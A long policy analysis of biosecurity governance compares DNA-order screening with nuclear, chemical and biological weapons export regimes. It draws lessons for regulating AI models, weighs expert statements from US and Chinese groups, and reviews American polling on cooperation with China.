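Mehta and Hopkins argue that DNA-order screening can spread largely through commercial interest. Foreign suppliers have to meet American standards to sell to American researchers. They would then prefer one certificate that counts everywhere, which would give governments a reason to align their rules with the ISO standard. Trade agreements could make each country's certificates valid in the others. This approach would also not require the United States and China to trust each other with information about suspicious orders.

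They put the American share of world purchasing at 30 to 40%, and suggest that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Neither number is firm. The first comes from a commercial report on the market for oligonucleotides, so it can't be compared directly with the 80% estimate, which concerns genes. The second rests on a note that about 75% of American life-sciences research is federally funded, but that figure doesn't imply half of global orders. If the American share is 35%, the middle of the range, and grantees place three-quarters of American orders, a rule for grantees would directly cover about 26% of the world's purchases. The true share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the largest buyers. The rule would reach half of global orders only if suppliers also applied the American checks to many customers it doesn't cover.

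IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* made an earlier version of the argument, but its 40% figure was the US share of the global market for synthetic biology as a whole. Similar percentages for different markets can make the evidence look more consistent than it is.

The behaviour of Chinese suppliers gives the claim some support. GenScript, which has close ties to China, helped found the IGSC in 2009, BGI joined in 2017, and Tsingke Biotech is also a member, though no Chinese law required them to join. But GenScript and BGI joined when the United States had no binding rule either. Their membership shows that companies with foreign customers want a good reputation, but not what an American legal requirement adds. It is also weak evidence about the many small suppliers that sell only in China and have no American sales to lose.

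The United States also can't use market access as a reward for safety while withdrawing it for other reasons, as it is starting to do. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the government must publish a first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, under a law that restricts federal purchasing from them, and has proposed to bar certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. A large Chinese DNA supplier on the list would lose part of its American business however well it screened orders.

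However, buyers may turn to suppliers that don't screen orders. This risk seems small for ordinary researchers, because screening adds little to the price or the wait for most orders, and a grantee who bought elsewhere would risk years of funding. Gammack's complaint about lost orders suggests that some customers do care about cost and delay, but there are no published figures on how many switch, and no study has followed would-be attackers.

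An attacker needs only one supplier that will ship, so the American share of the market is the wrong measure for this threat. The November policy does not stop a private person in the United States from ordering abroad. The Senate bill would do more, because it covers sales to buyers without federal funding. But a foreign supplier that does not screen orders could still serve customers in its own country and in others without a screening rule.

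So Mehta and Hopkins are probably right about the large exporters, and the critics are probably right about the small suppliers. For small suppliers, Zakaria and colleagues recommend a common minimum standard that rises in steps, starting with free software and a few basic customer checks. They fear that suppliers in poorer countries will give up on screening altogether if leading countries present the most advanced methods as the minimum requirement. This is a sensible objection to exporting the whole American standard, but the United States need not wait, because a strict rule at home doesn't conflict with a gradually rising standard abroad.

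Grantees have to know which suppliers are certified, but a public list also reveals which are not. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. ChinaTalk's proposal that the United States and China publish how much of their markets screening covers would be compatible with that if they published only totals, without naming suppliers.

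### From DNA orders to AI models

DNA screening partly substitutes for rules on AI models because it works the same way whichever model a customer used. A government that can't control foreign open-weight models can still require checks on the DNA that companies sell in its territory. Monrad and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on screening. They say that, because of technical advances in the six months before they wrote, checks on gene-length orders are no longer enough on their own, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless suppliers improve them. They are prepared to move to other controls if screening stops working.

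DNA-order screening works best as a model for rules on hosted AI services. Chatbot companies and DNA makers both handle each request separately, and both can identify the customer, refuse, keep a record and correct a mistake before the next request arrives. The history of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) suggests that a handful of such companies can agree on decent standards by themselves, but that those standards don't apply to companies that don't join.

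The comparison with DNA-order screening fails for open-weight models. A careless DNA supplier has limited output, must ship physical packages and has an address inspectors can visit. If a government closes the supplier, its supply stops, but closing an AI developer leaves downloaded copies of its model available. Compulsory screening is also a much smaller burden for a DNA supplier, which can keep selling nearly everything it sells now, than a ban on publishing weights is for a developer whose business depends on publishing them. The wide support for compulsory screening, including from AI companies whose products it would not restrict, is therefore a poor guide to how governments and companies would respond to limits on models.

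Benchtop synthesisers fall between the two. As with a downloaded model, the maker cannot see how the machine is used. The November policy therefore requires new machines sold to grantees to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with narrow exceptions for offline work. The requirement does not cover machines already in laboratories. The policy only encourages makers to buy back or exchange these, though buy-backs can at least reduce their number.

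## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons precedents

Governments have regulated weapons materials for longer than DNA orders. In the 1970s, several countries that exported nuclear technology adopted a strict rule at home and tried to persuade other exporters to follow, as supporters of acting first recommend for AI. A common rule came sixteen years after the first national one, and the early national rules were only part of the reason it was adopted.

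### The gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the material and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

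The treaty also restricts exports. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under nuclear safeguards. For a customer outside the treaty, these safeguards cover only the imported items and whatever they produce. Suppose such a country has enough uranium of its own for one reactor. If it imports fuel for its power station, inspectors will monitor the power station, but the country can then use its own uranium in a plant they never see. A supplier can close this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards, under which the customer must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection before buying anything.

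The treaty doesn't list the equipment it covers, so in 1971 a group of exporters formed the Zangger Committee to agree on a list. Under the conditions they added in 1974, a customer outside the treaty had to promise not to use the items for a nuclear explosion, accept safeguards on the items and on any material made with them, and pass the items on only to buyers who accepted the same terms (Strulak, 1993, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The committee did not require full-scope safeguards. France, a major exporter, did not take part because it had not joined the treaty.

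### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied the research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two countries agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, traces the response to a conversation that July between US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff. In 1975 the United States brought together the main suppliers in London: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The group later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

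The seven countries agreed quickly on most things. By the end of 1975 they had a list of technologies and guidelines that required nuclear safeguards on exported items, physical protection against theft, and restraint in selling plants that could make bomb material. Eight more countries joined, and all fifteen published the guidelines in February 1978. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

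The seven exporting countries could not agree on full-scope nuclear safeguards. British officials thought that four of them were in favour and that two more would go along if France did. France refused because it did not want to tie its exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory, and it worried that developing countries would see the exporters as ganging up on them. Although it rejected the general rule, France gave way on the export that worried the others most, the planned sale to Pakistan of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

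The group held its last London meeting in September 1977. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but President Carter's new administration cared most about reprocessing and had started a separate international study of it. The members had already failed to agree on full-scope safeguards, and France saw little point in more meetings. The group did not meet again until March 1991.

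Several members had meanwhile adopted the full-scope condition on their own. According to Strulak, Canada did so in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. The United States, the largest exporter among them, was not the first.

Section 306 of the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* barred American exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive nuclear technology to any country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards covered all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities. Customers had between 18 and 24 months to comply. The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously damage American security or non-proliferation aims, and Congress could overrule the waiver. The law also required the president to seek common export policies with other countries, so the United States acted first while trying to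 harmonise the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists the safeguards requirement among the law's strict conditions on nuclear exports.

The first hard case was India, whose nuclear test had prompted the rule. India relied on American uranium for its power station at Tarapur but rejected full-scope nuclear safeguards as a violation of its sovereignty. In 1980 President Carter made an exception and approved further shipments. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. Two years later France replaced the United States as the supplier, with American agreement.

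### What the United States lost

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, looked for commercial damage from the law. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), GAO calculated that the American share of reactor capacity exported to the non-communist world fell from 86% in 1970–73 to 45% in 1974–77 and 39% in 1978–80.

Most of that fall came before the law. The yearly figures vary widely because few reactors were on sale. American companies sold none in 1977, the year before the law took effect, won 60% of the capacity in 1978 and 51% in 1979, and sold none in 1980. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) attributes the longer decline mainly to foreign competitors, some of which had learned the business from technology that American companies sold them. GAO found little evidence that the law itself had lost American companies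 any sales, though earlier American restrictions had helped lose them reactor orders in Brazil and Iran.

The best documented loss was in Argentina. An American company was a leading contender to supply a reactor vessel and other parts, but Argentina would not accept full-scope nuclear safeguards, and a German company got the contract. Industry officials valued the contract at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years. This was a clear case of displacement, but West Germany had accepted the London guidelines, so Argentina still had to accept safeguards on what it bought. The case matters for AI because a common minimum standard still applied after the stricter supplier lost the sale.

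Some of the damage was to trust. In late 1980 Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American manufacturers, asked for international bids for the first time. It wanted each bidder's government to commit within four months to issuing the export licences. Commerce Department officials thought Argentina had chosen a type of reactor that runs on natural uranium partly to avoid depending on foreign enriched fuel. French officials warned GAO that refusing to sell technology might push countries to develop their own. Argentina seemed to prove them right in 1983, when it announced that it had secretly built a uranium enrichment plant.

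Governments that shared the law's aims also disliked how the United States pursued them. Australia had stricter export rules of its own but thought American policy too unilateral. Japan and West Germany felt they were bearing the burden of a problem they had not caused. Many customers objected that the United States was changing the terms of existing agreements, and a provision for yearly review made them expect still tighter rules. A country that acts first on AI could avoid some of this resentment by applying new conditions only to new models and contracts, and by announcing when it will revise those conditions.

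### Whether the American law or Iraq produced the common rule

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Six countries adopt the full-scope condition |
| Mid-1980s | Some members try to reopen the question with the others and fail |
| 1989–90 | Japan and then Germany adopt the condition |
| 1990 | A committee at an NPT review conference calls on all suppliers to adopt it |
| March 1991 | The group meets again, and France signals that it is ready to accept the condition |
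| Mid-1991 | Inspectors uncover the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme |
| April 1992 | The group adopts the condition for all significant new exports |
| August 1992 | France joins the NPT |

The American law does not seem to have been decisive, since Japan took eleven years to follow it and Germany twelve. Poland and Czechoslovakia acted in the same year as the United States, but they were Soviet allies and were probably following Moscow. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who took part in the London meetings and chaired the one in 1992, blames the long delay on the commercial interests of some suppliers. The American example did nothing to reduce those interests and may have increased them, since each customer the United States turned away was a possible sale for another supplier.

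Stewart considers Iraq the main reason the group met again. The Gulf War, which ended a few days before the March 1991 meeting, certainly made governments more willing to act. But inspectors found Iraq's hidden plants only later that year, and by then France had already changed its position. Stewart and Strulak also report that some suppliers had wanted to control a wider range of goods before the war.

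The full-scope condition would not have stopped Iraq, which is a further reason to doubt that Iraq explains it. As a member of the NPT, Iraq already had full-scope nuclear safeguards. It had evaded them by building undeclared plants and by buying dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses and were not on the suppliers' list. Iraq therefore explains the new controls on dual-use goods, and the stronger inspections introduced later, much better than it explains the full-scope condition.

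The immediate cause was probably France's decision to join the NPT. With the Cold War over, staying outside the treaty brought France little benefit and weakened its voice on disarmament. According to Stewart, Iraq also contributed to the decision. With France joining, every member of the group would be a party to the treaty, so the condition would no longer hinder trade between them.

The early national rules then made agreement easy. Most members had already accepted the condition, so in 1992 they had little left to give up and some reason to want their competitors bound as well. British officials noted that national terms had varied and that countries had applied them inconsistently, and they welcomed a "common, and reasonably high, standard". But the countries that acted first could not bring about the common rule until the main holdout changed its mind for other reasons. The United States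 deserves only part of the credit, because Canada, Australia and Sweden had acted before it.

This history gives little support to the concern, drawn from Hoel's model of pollution, that acting first weakens a later agreement. The London meetings ended six months before the American law passed, and the suppliers eventually adopted a rule about as strict as the American one. The law did cause resentment, and by 1981 none of the common policies it called for had been fully accepted. But France had already refused the condition when the United States was only proposing it.

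The suppliers stopped meeting because they could not agree on a full-scope rule, and the break did more harm than the lack of the rule because it kept them from working on other questions they probably could have settled. As early as 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses, for a plant to enrich uranium. Inverters were not on the suppliers' list. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports and asked other countries that made inverters, or might make them, to do the same. It did not ask the Soviet Union because it feared the Soviets would use the request to win influence in Pakistan. Some countries agreed, but they acted slowly and controlled different goods, and by 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges. A common list of dual-use goods took effect only in January 1993.

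### How the nuclear rules hold together

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, the group has no secretariat or budget of its own, and each government decides on its own exports. According to the group's official history (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), a member that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others, and they do not approve the same sale without consulting it first. A buyer refused by one member therefore can't simply go to another.

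The same idea could reduce displacement between AI companies. A company that refused to give an institution its full biology functions could notify other companies, which would then ask why before accepting the same applicant. Companies would need privacy rules and a way for applicants to correct mistakes. This would not help with open-weight models, because people can use them without applying.

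The group has grown from seven members to 48, including some of its former critics. Argentina, which had given its contract to a German company to avoid the American condition, accepted the guidelines in December 1992 and chaired the group in 2025–26. By the early 1990s, Argentina was becoming an exporter, and exporters have more reason than customers to join such a group. There may be a similar opportunity to recruit countries that now mainly use foreign AI models but are beginning to publish their own.

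Iraq's success in hiding plants from inspectors led to a second reform. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the IAEA introduced some new measures at once under its existing legal powers, such as assessing a country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one plant at a time. The rest needed each country's consent, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared activities.

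The Additional Protocol is voluntary, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 137 countries that had both the protocol and full-scope nuclear safeguards in force at the end of 2024, and another 47 that had only the safeguards. After 27 years, the stronger standard still does not cover a quarter of the countries it was meant for, although hardly anyone opposes it in principle. Some governments think the protocol adds an unnecessary burden, and Egypt has refused to accept new obligations until Israel joins the NPT or a regional ban on nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021).

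Suppliers could have made the protocol a condition of exports, as they did with full-scope nuclear safeguards, but common conditions spread slowly even between the suppliers' own groups. According to a paper for the NPT Review Conference (2005), the Zangger Committee was still discussing whether to require full-scope safeguards thirteen years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had done so.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a large exception to its rule for India, which had tested weapons again in 1998 and still refused to join the NPT. The United States wanted nuclear trade with India, and the group, which decides by consensus, agreed to allow exports to India's civilian plants. In return, India separated these plants from its military ones, placed them under nuclear safeguards, promised to sign an Additional Protocol and continued its pause on nuclear tests. It did not have to open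 its military plants to inspectors.

Supporters could say that the exemption brought more Indian plants under inspection than thirty years of refusal had. Critics could reply that India had waited until it was exempted from the rule, and that other countries would learn from this. Both are right, and the case also shows that a common rule depends on the continued support of the country that pushed hardest for it. India is still not a full member of the group. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, India and Pakistan have applied, but members have turned them down because they are outside the treaty.

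### The Australia Group and the charge of being a cartel

Governments harmonised their controls on chemical weapons ingredients more quickly and less formally. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and Iraq turned out to have bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The United States and several other governments restricted exports of these chemicals, but their lists differed, so buyers could look for a country that had left out the chemical they wanted. In 1985 Australia invited 15 countries and the European Commission to compare their lists.

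The Australia Group has no treaty. Its members agree on common control lists and put them into their own laws, and each decides whether to license an export. By the early 1990s they controlled about 50 chemicals and had added pathogens, toxins and equipment that could be used to make biological weapons. They also follow the nuclear suppliers' practice that before approving a sale another member has refused, they consult that member. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, count 42 member countries and the European Union.

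In this case, acting first hardly conflicted with harmonising. Governments restricted exports within weeks of learning about the danger and began to align their rules a year later. It helped that the restrictions cost exporters little, since the chemicals on the first lists made up a tiny part of the trade, and that no exporter wanted its name connected with poison gas. Common lists also removed the fear that a competitor would take the business, which had long kept the nuclear suppliers from agreeing.

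Countries outside these groups have long called them cartels. Iran and other developing countries argue that the Biological Weapons Convention entitles its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and that a small group has no right to restrict trade with members that comply with it. Critics made the same complaint about the nuclear suppliers and accused them of using security as an excuse to protect their commercial lead.

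The suppliers' best answer to this complaint is that they rarely refuse exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries whose nuclear programmes were not open to inspection. Supplier groups have also invited new exporters to join, whereas a cartel would keep competitors out. These points do not fully answer the complaint, because the excluded countries had no say in rules that affect them. The complaint also had consequences, since France gave the likely anger of developing countries as a reason to stop the nuclear suppliers' meetings in 1977.

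AI standards written by a few rich countries will meet the same objection, especially if they restrict biological tools that researchers elsewhere use against local diseases. Publishing the rules and the reasons for refusals would help, as would a clear way for countries to qualify for access. Membership can also win over critics, as with India, which criticised the Australia Group for years before joining in 2018. China has not joined but adopted similar lists in 2002, which suggests that a group's common list can spread beyond its members.

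### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent closest in subject to AI biosecurity, but it has the weakest design. It also began with one country acting first. In 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which he considered too unpredictable to be useful. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and possessing biological weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined.

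Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because it required them to give up little they wanted to keep and did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people. The convention gave other members no way to inspect the site. Patrick and Barton still count the taboo on using these weapons among the best-observed norms in world politics, but they also cite the US government's judgement that Russia and North Korea have secret programmes today.

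They compare the resources of the bodies that support the three weapons treaties:

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Implementation Support Unit | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | IAEA |
| Yearly budget | $2.1 million | $83.5 million | $387 million |
| Staff | 4 | 500 | 2,497 |
| Inspections | None | Yes | Yes |

The IAEA's figures include its work to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so they overstate the difference somewhat.

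Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification in 1994. The draft required them to declare facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, and provided for routine visits to those facilities and short-notice investigations when one member suspected another. In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration rejected it. US officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would hamper legitimate research, endanger companies' secrets and reduce national sovereignty. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry.

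The American objection was partly sound. The same organisms, equipment and skills can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a weapons programme needs little space. Patrick and Barton imagine inspectors who find a team in a high-security laboratory altering a deadly virus. The scientists say they are working on a vaccine, and the inspectors have no easy way to prove otherwise. But the United States was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, and the convention has had no verification in the 25 years since. Members can voluntarily send each other reports on their activities, but many don't. The UN Secretary-General can order an investigation if someone appears to have used biological weapons, but has never done so.

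In 2022 the United States said it was ready to discuss the subject again, and members set up a working group on ways to strengthen the convention. Russia and Iran resisted firmer steps and were able to block them because all decisions need consensus. The group was to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027, and preferably by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it failed to agree on a first package, which would have created one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation.

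In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a sharp change from the American position of 2001. Trump did not explain what the system would check. AI could plausibly compare countries' reports with scientific publications, equipment purchases and outbreak data, and flag inconsistencies. A few officials could not do this by hand for more than 180 countries.

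Such a system would still need information that governments have not agreed to provide, and it could not detect a scientist's intentions any better than an inspector can. Russia and China would also be unlikely to accept the findings of an American model whose workings they could not examine. But if the United States let every member examine the model, a government that wanted to cheat could practise until it could evade detection. The institutes that test AI models face much the same conflict when they decide whether to share their biology questions.

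INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) are more modest. INHR runs talks between American, Chinese and other experts, and its recommendations have the support of bodies from the United States, China, Russia and India. It asks governments to consider a way of giving the convention's members scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. Only four of the twenty recommendations concern international cooperation. Most of the others are steps a government can take alone, such as testing models, screening DNA orders and naming a responsible agency. Experts from rival countries apparently found it easier to agree on these steps than on joint action.

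Patrick and Barton want willing countries to stay in the Biological Weapons Convention while forming smaller groups that go further. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the United States and its allies set up to fight money laundering. The Australia Group already does something similar for exports. Its common lists have done more to keep dangerous equipment from people who would misuse it than the convention could without inspectors, though only among countries that chose to join.

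### Testing the precedents against AI

The time from the first national step to a common rule varied a great deal:

| Rule | First national step | Common rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons | 1969 | 1972 | 3 |
| Export controls on ingredients for chemical weapons | 1984 | Early 1990s, with talks from 1985 | About 7 |
| Full-scope nuclear safeguards as a condition of exports | 1976 | 1992 | 16 |
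| Inspections to verify the ban on biological weapons | None | None | None |

Governments agreed fastest on the rules that burdened them least. A country could also benefit from taking each of the first three steps alone. Inspections are different, because a country that opened its laboratories alone would expose its secrets and learn nothing about anyone else's. This evidence suggests that countries can start testing their own AI models first, because the results are useful even if no other country does the same. Checking what other countries' developers have built requires negotiation.

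Few countries exported nuclear technology, yet France's reluctance still delayed the rule on full-scope safeguards for years. Leading general-purpose AI models come from even fewer countries, so a group of AI suppliers could start with just the United States and China. China's position on open-weight models would then matter as much as France's did on safeguards. Biological AI models resemble neither case because their developers are so widely spread. Those developers also show little sign of holding back the riskier tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports an analysis that found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people can get it.

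Nuclear rules also depend on material that inspectors can count. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier that regrets a sale can stop deliveries, as the United States threatened to do at Tarapur. A company that hosts an AI model has at least as much control, but loses it if it publishes the weights. Export controls don't solve this problem, because both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group exempt information that is already public. Filtering the training data doesn't solve it either. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who partly restored an ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out.

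The nuclear suppliers had another advantage. When Canada and the United States adopted their strict condition, they did not have to invent a test, because the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for years. The condition fitted into one sentence of law, and any other supplier could copy it and know what it meant. So the best-known case of acting first relied on a method of measurement that countries already shared. The IAEA's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, whereas AI has no inspectorate, and its common test methods don't yet cover most of what matters for biology. This is a good argument for harmonising measurement early, but not for delaying national rules until that work is finished, since Canada acted 15 years before Iraq showed how much the inspectors were missing.

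Control lists are the part of these regimes that would work least well for AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not update its list between 1978 and 1991, and during that time Pakistan and Iraq bought items that were not on it. The group later took three years, from 2010 to 2013, to review the list thoroughly and agree on 54 changes. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A list of dangerous models would be out of date before governments agreed on it, so a rule would work better if it named dangerous capabilities and required models to be tested for them.

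In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly made up for gaps in its control lists by adopting a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear weapons programme. An equivalent rule for AI would let officials require tests of any model they have good reason to suspect, including models below the thresholds for size or training data. Companies would want limits on this power, particularly after the sudden American order against Anthropic's models.

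Someone also has to notice a new danger in time. In the 1970s a government spotted Pakistan's interest in inverters but had no forum in which to raise it. With AI, the developers will usually know first. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts, also at Asilomar. They call for a standing forum in which AI companies and security experts decide together which new abilities need closer attention or limits. Such a forum would be most useful if it kept meeting when its members disagreed about the hardest question, which the nuclear suppliers failed to do for more than thirteen years.

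## Expert judgement and negotiations between governments

Much of the advice governments get on AI and biological weapons comes from small groups of experts who meet for a few days and publish what they agree on. Their advice is good evidence of what people from rival countries can accept, but weaker evidence of what would work, because nobody has yet tried most of the measures.

### What the experts recommend

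RAND and NTI brought together about 25 experts from governments, companies and research institutions during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The participants answered questionnaires before meeting in three sessions. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists eight actions they proposed, including forming "coalitions of the willing", which go ahead without waiting for everyone else, and developing international standards, including unified safety frameworks. The participants apparently saw no need to choose between these two. They also strongly supported "if-then" rules, in which a defined trigger leads to a response agreed in advance, much like the thresholds that Bloomfield and colleagues wanted. The organisers chose the participants, so the workshop doesn't show how common these views are among experts.

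RAND's August 2026 strategy rests on analysis more than on a meeting. Its researchers mapped the actions that could lead to an AI-enabled biological attack and looked for points where a protection could interrupt them. The nine measures they chose fall into four groups:

- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including AI safeguards for open models;
- one extends the screening of products and customers to more of the materials an attacker would need;
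- three deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and a fast response to outbreaks;
- two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

RAND found that several of these nine measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Sharing warning signs between governments is the clearest case, since it needs a partner. Access limits and screening also work less well when a blocked user can go abroad. A fast response to outbreaks is probably affected least, because a country can stockpile treatments and prepare hospitals whatever its neighbours do. The finding therefore supports coordinating on particular measures, but not delaying all nine until other countries are ready.

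According to RAND, cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources, but a well-funded group can work around such barriers, so a government has to raise the group's costs or its chance of getting caught. Such a group can also buy from a foreign supplier more easily. National rules may therefore work better against amateurs than against organised groups, except when everything the amateur needs can be downloaded for free.

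The recommendations submitted at the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2025 came out of a long-running dialogue that mainly concerns military AI. INHR and the Washington think tank CNAS run it for retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from 13 countries. A working group on AI and biology began in May 2024 and met in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai. Its members took part as individuals, and the text doesn't necessarily reflect every member's views. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including INHR. CNAS helped draft it but has a policy of not endorsing anything. The charity Founders Pledge paid for the dialogue.

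According to the text, governments should require regular safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks and consider what should happen after a worrying result. They should avoid testing a model's dangerous designs in a laboratory if that could create something dangerous. Where competition keeps companies from adopting good practices voluntarily, governments should consider making those practices compulsory. Each government should also name an official technical contact for the others.

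In April 2026 a group led by AI scientists met for three days at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin, computer scientists from Canada, China and the United States, started the series in 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the group's statement in Chinese and English. The signatories say that leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, have a special responsibility for coordination. But they want each of these countries to build its own capacity to test whether models help experts or novices misuse biology. Officials would get early access to the riskiest models, so that developers don't make the important judgements alone.

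For cyberattacks, the signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to write these into a legal compact. They don't ask for such a compact in biology. This may be because they consider the cyber threat imminent and the biological one somewhat further off, or because there is no defensible biology threshold. The only biological measure for which they call directly for international coordination is compulsory DNA-order screening, as "an immediate priority".

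The same measure appears in a joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The statement came out of Track II talks, in which participants don't negotiate for their governments. The two organisations want compulsory screening of orders and customers, in line with each country's laws and practices. They also want experts to write joint standards for overseeing risky biological research, as a reference for governments. They agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and call for frameworks against it.

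A Chinese arms control body's public request for compulsory screening is informative because China has no national screening rule. The phrase about domestic laws probably made the request easier, since it lets China write its own rule instead of adopting an American one.

### How much the agreement between experts proves

These recommendations resemble one another partly because many of the same people and organisations took part. NTI helped run the Paris workshop and co-wrote the statement with the Chinese association. It also hosts the AIxBio Global Forum, which published NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* with 43 signatories. Bengio and Yao also signed the forum's statement, as did Steph Guerra, who later led RAND's 2026 study, and Tom Inglesby, who co-wrote the *Science* article that set out the dispute. Five of the organisations that endorsed INHR's text also have someone among the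 forum's signatories. The agreement is therefore closer to one community's view than to several independent findings.

Some of the people whose consent matters most have not signed. Only one of the forum's 43 signatories is listed as working for a developer of leading general-purpose models, Anthropic, and none is listed as working for the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open-weight models. INHR's endorsers include no developer of leading general-purpose models. Experts who think the danger is exaggerated also have little reason to attend these meetings or sign the results.

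The missing companies may partly explain why the statements are so cautious about open weights. INHR's supporters ask governments only to consider when it might be appropriate to regulate open-weight models. The London signatories recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, though they admit this is not a lasting solution by itself. They also want the most dangerous biological abilities limited to vetted users until other defences improve, but don't address how this could apply to a model that anyone can download. NTI and its Chinese partner do not discuss the subject. An agreed expert position would have been most useful on open-weight models, because that is where an American rule can achieve least without China's cooperation.

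The statements are more reliable as a guide to what negotiators could try first. If Chinese and American experts, including some with links to their governments, can sign a call for compulsory screening of DNA orders, a proposal for it is unlikely to insult either side. But governments, unlike signatories, have to pay when a measure turns out to be expensive and answer to the companies that bear the cost.

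### What American voters think

NTI and ReThink Media commissioned a poll on working with China just before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered American voters between 10 and 14 September. The results, according to 余, in *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report, were roughly these:

- 79% said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism serves American national security.
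- 85% preferred working with China to reduce the risks of AI over winning the AI race as soon as possible.
- 82% supported shared American and Chinese safety rules to make it less likely that people use new technologies to create or alter pathogens and cause harm.

The English questions may have been worded a little differently. About three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation, a smaller share than among Democrats. Only 34% of all respondents thought the United States should treat China as an adversary in AI development.

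NTI promotes this kind of cooperation, and the questions made it easy to support. The second question asked voters to choose between reducing risk and hurrying, without mentioning that the United States might lose its lead. A Politico poll that same month did mention falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that voters in that poll were split on whether falling behind was acceptable, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

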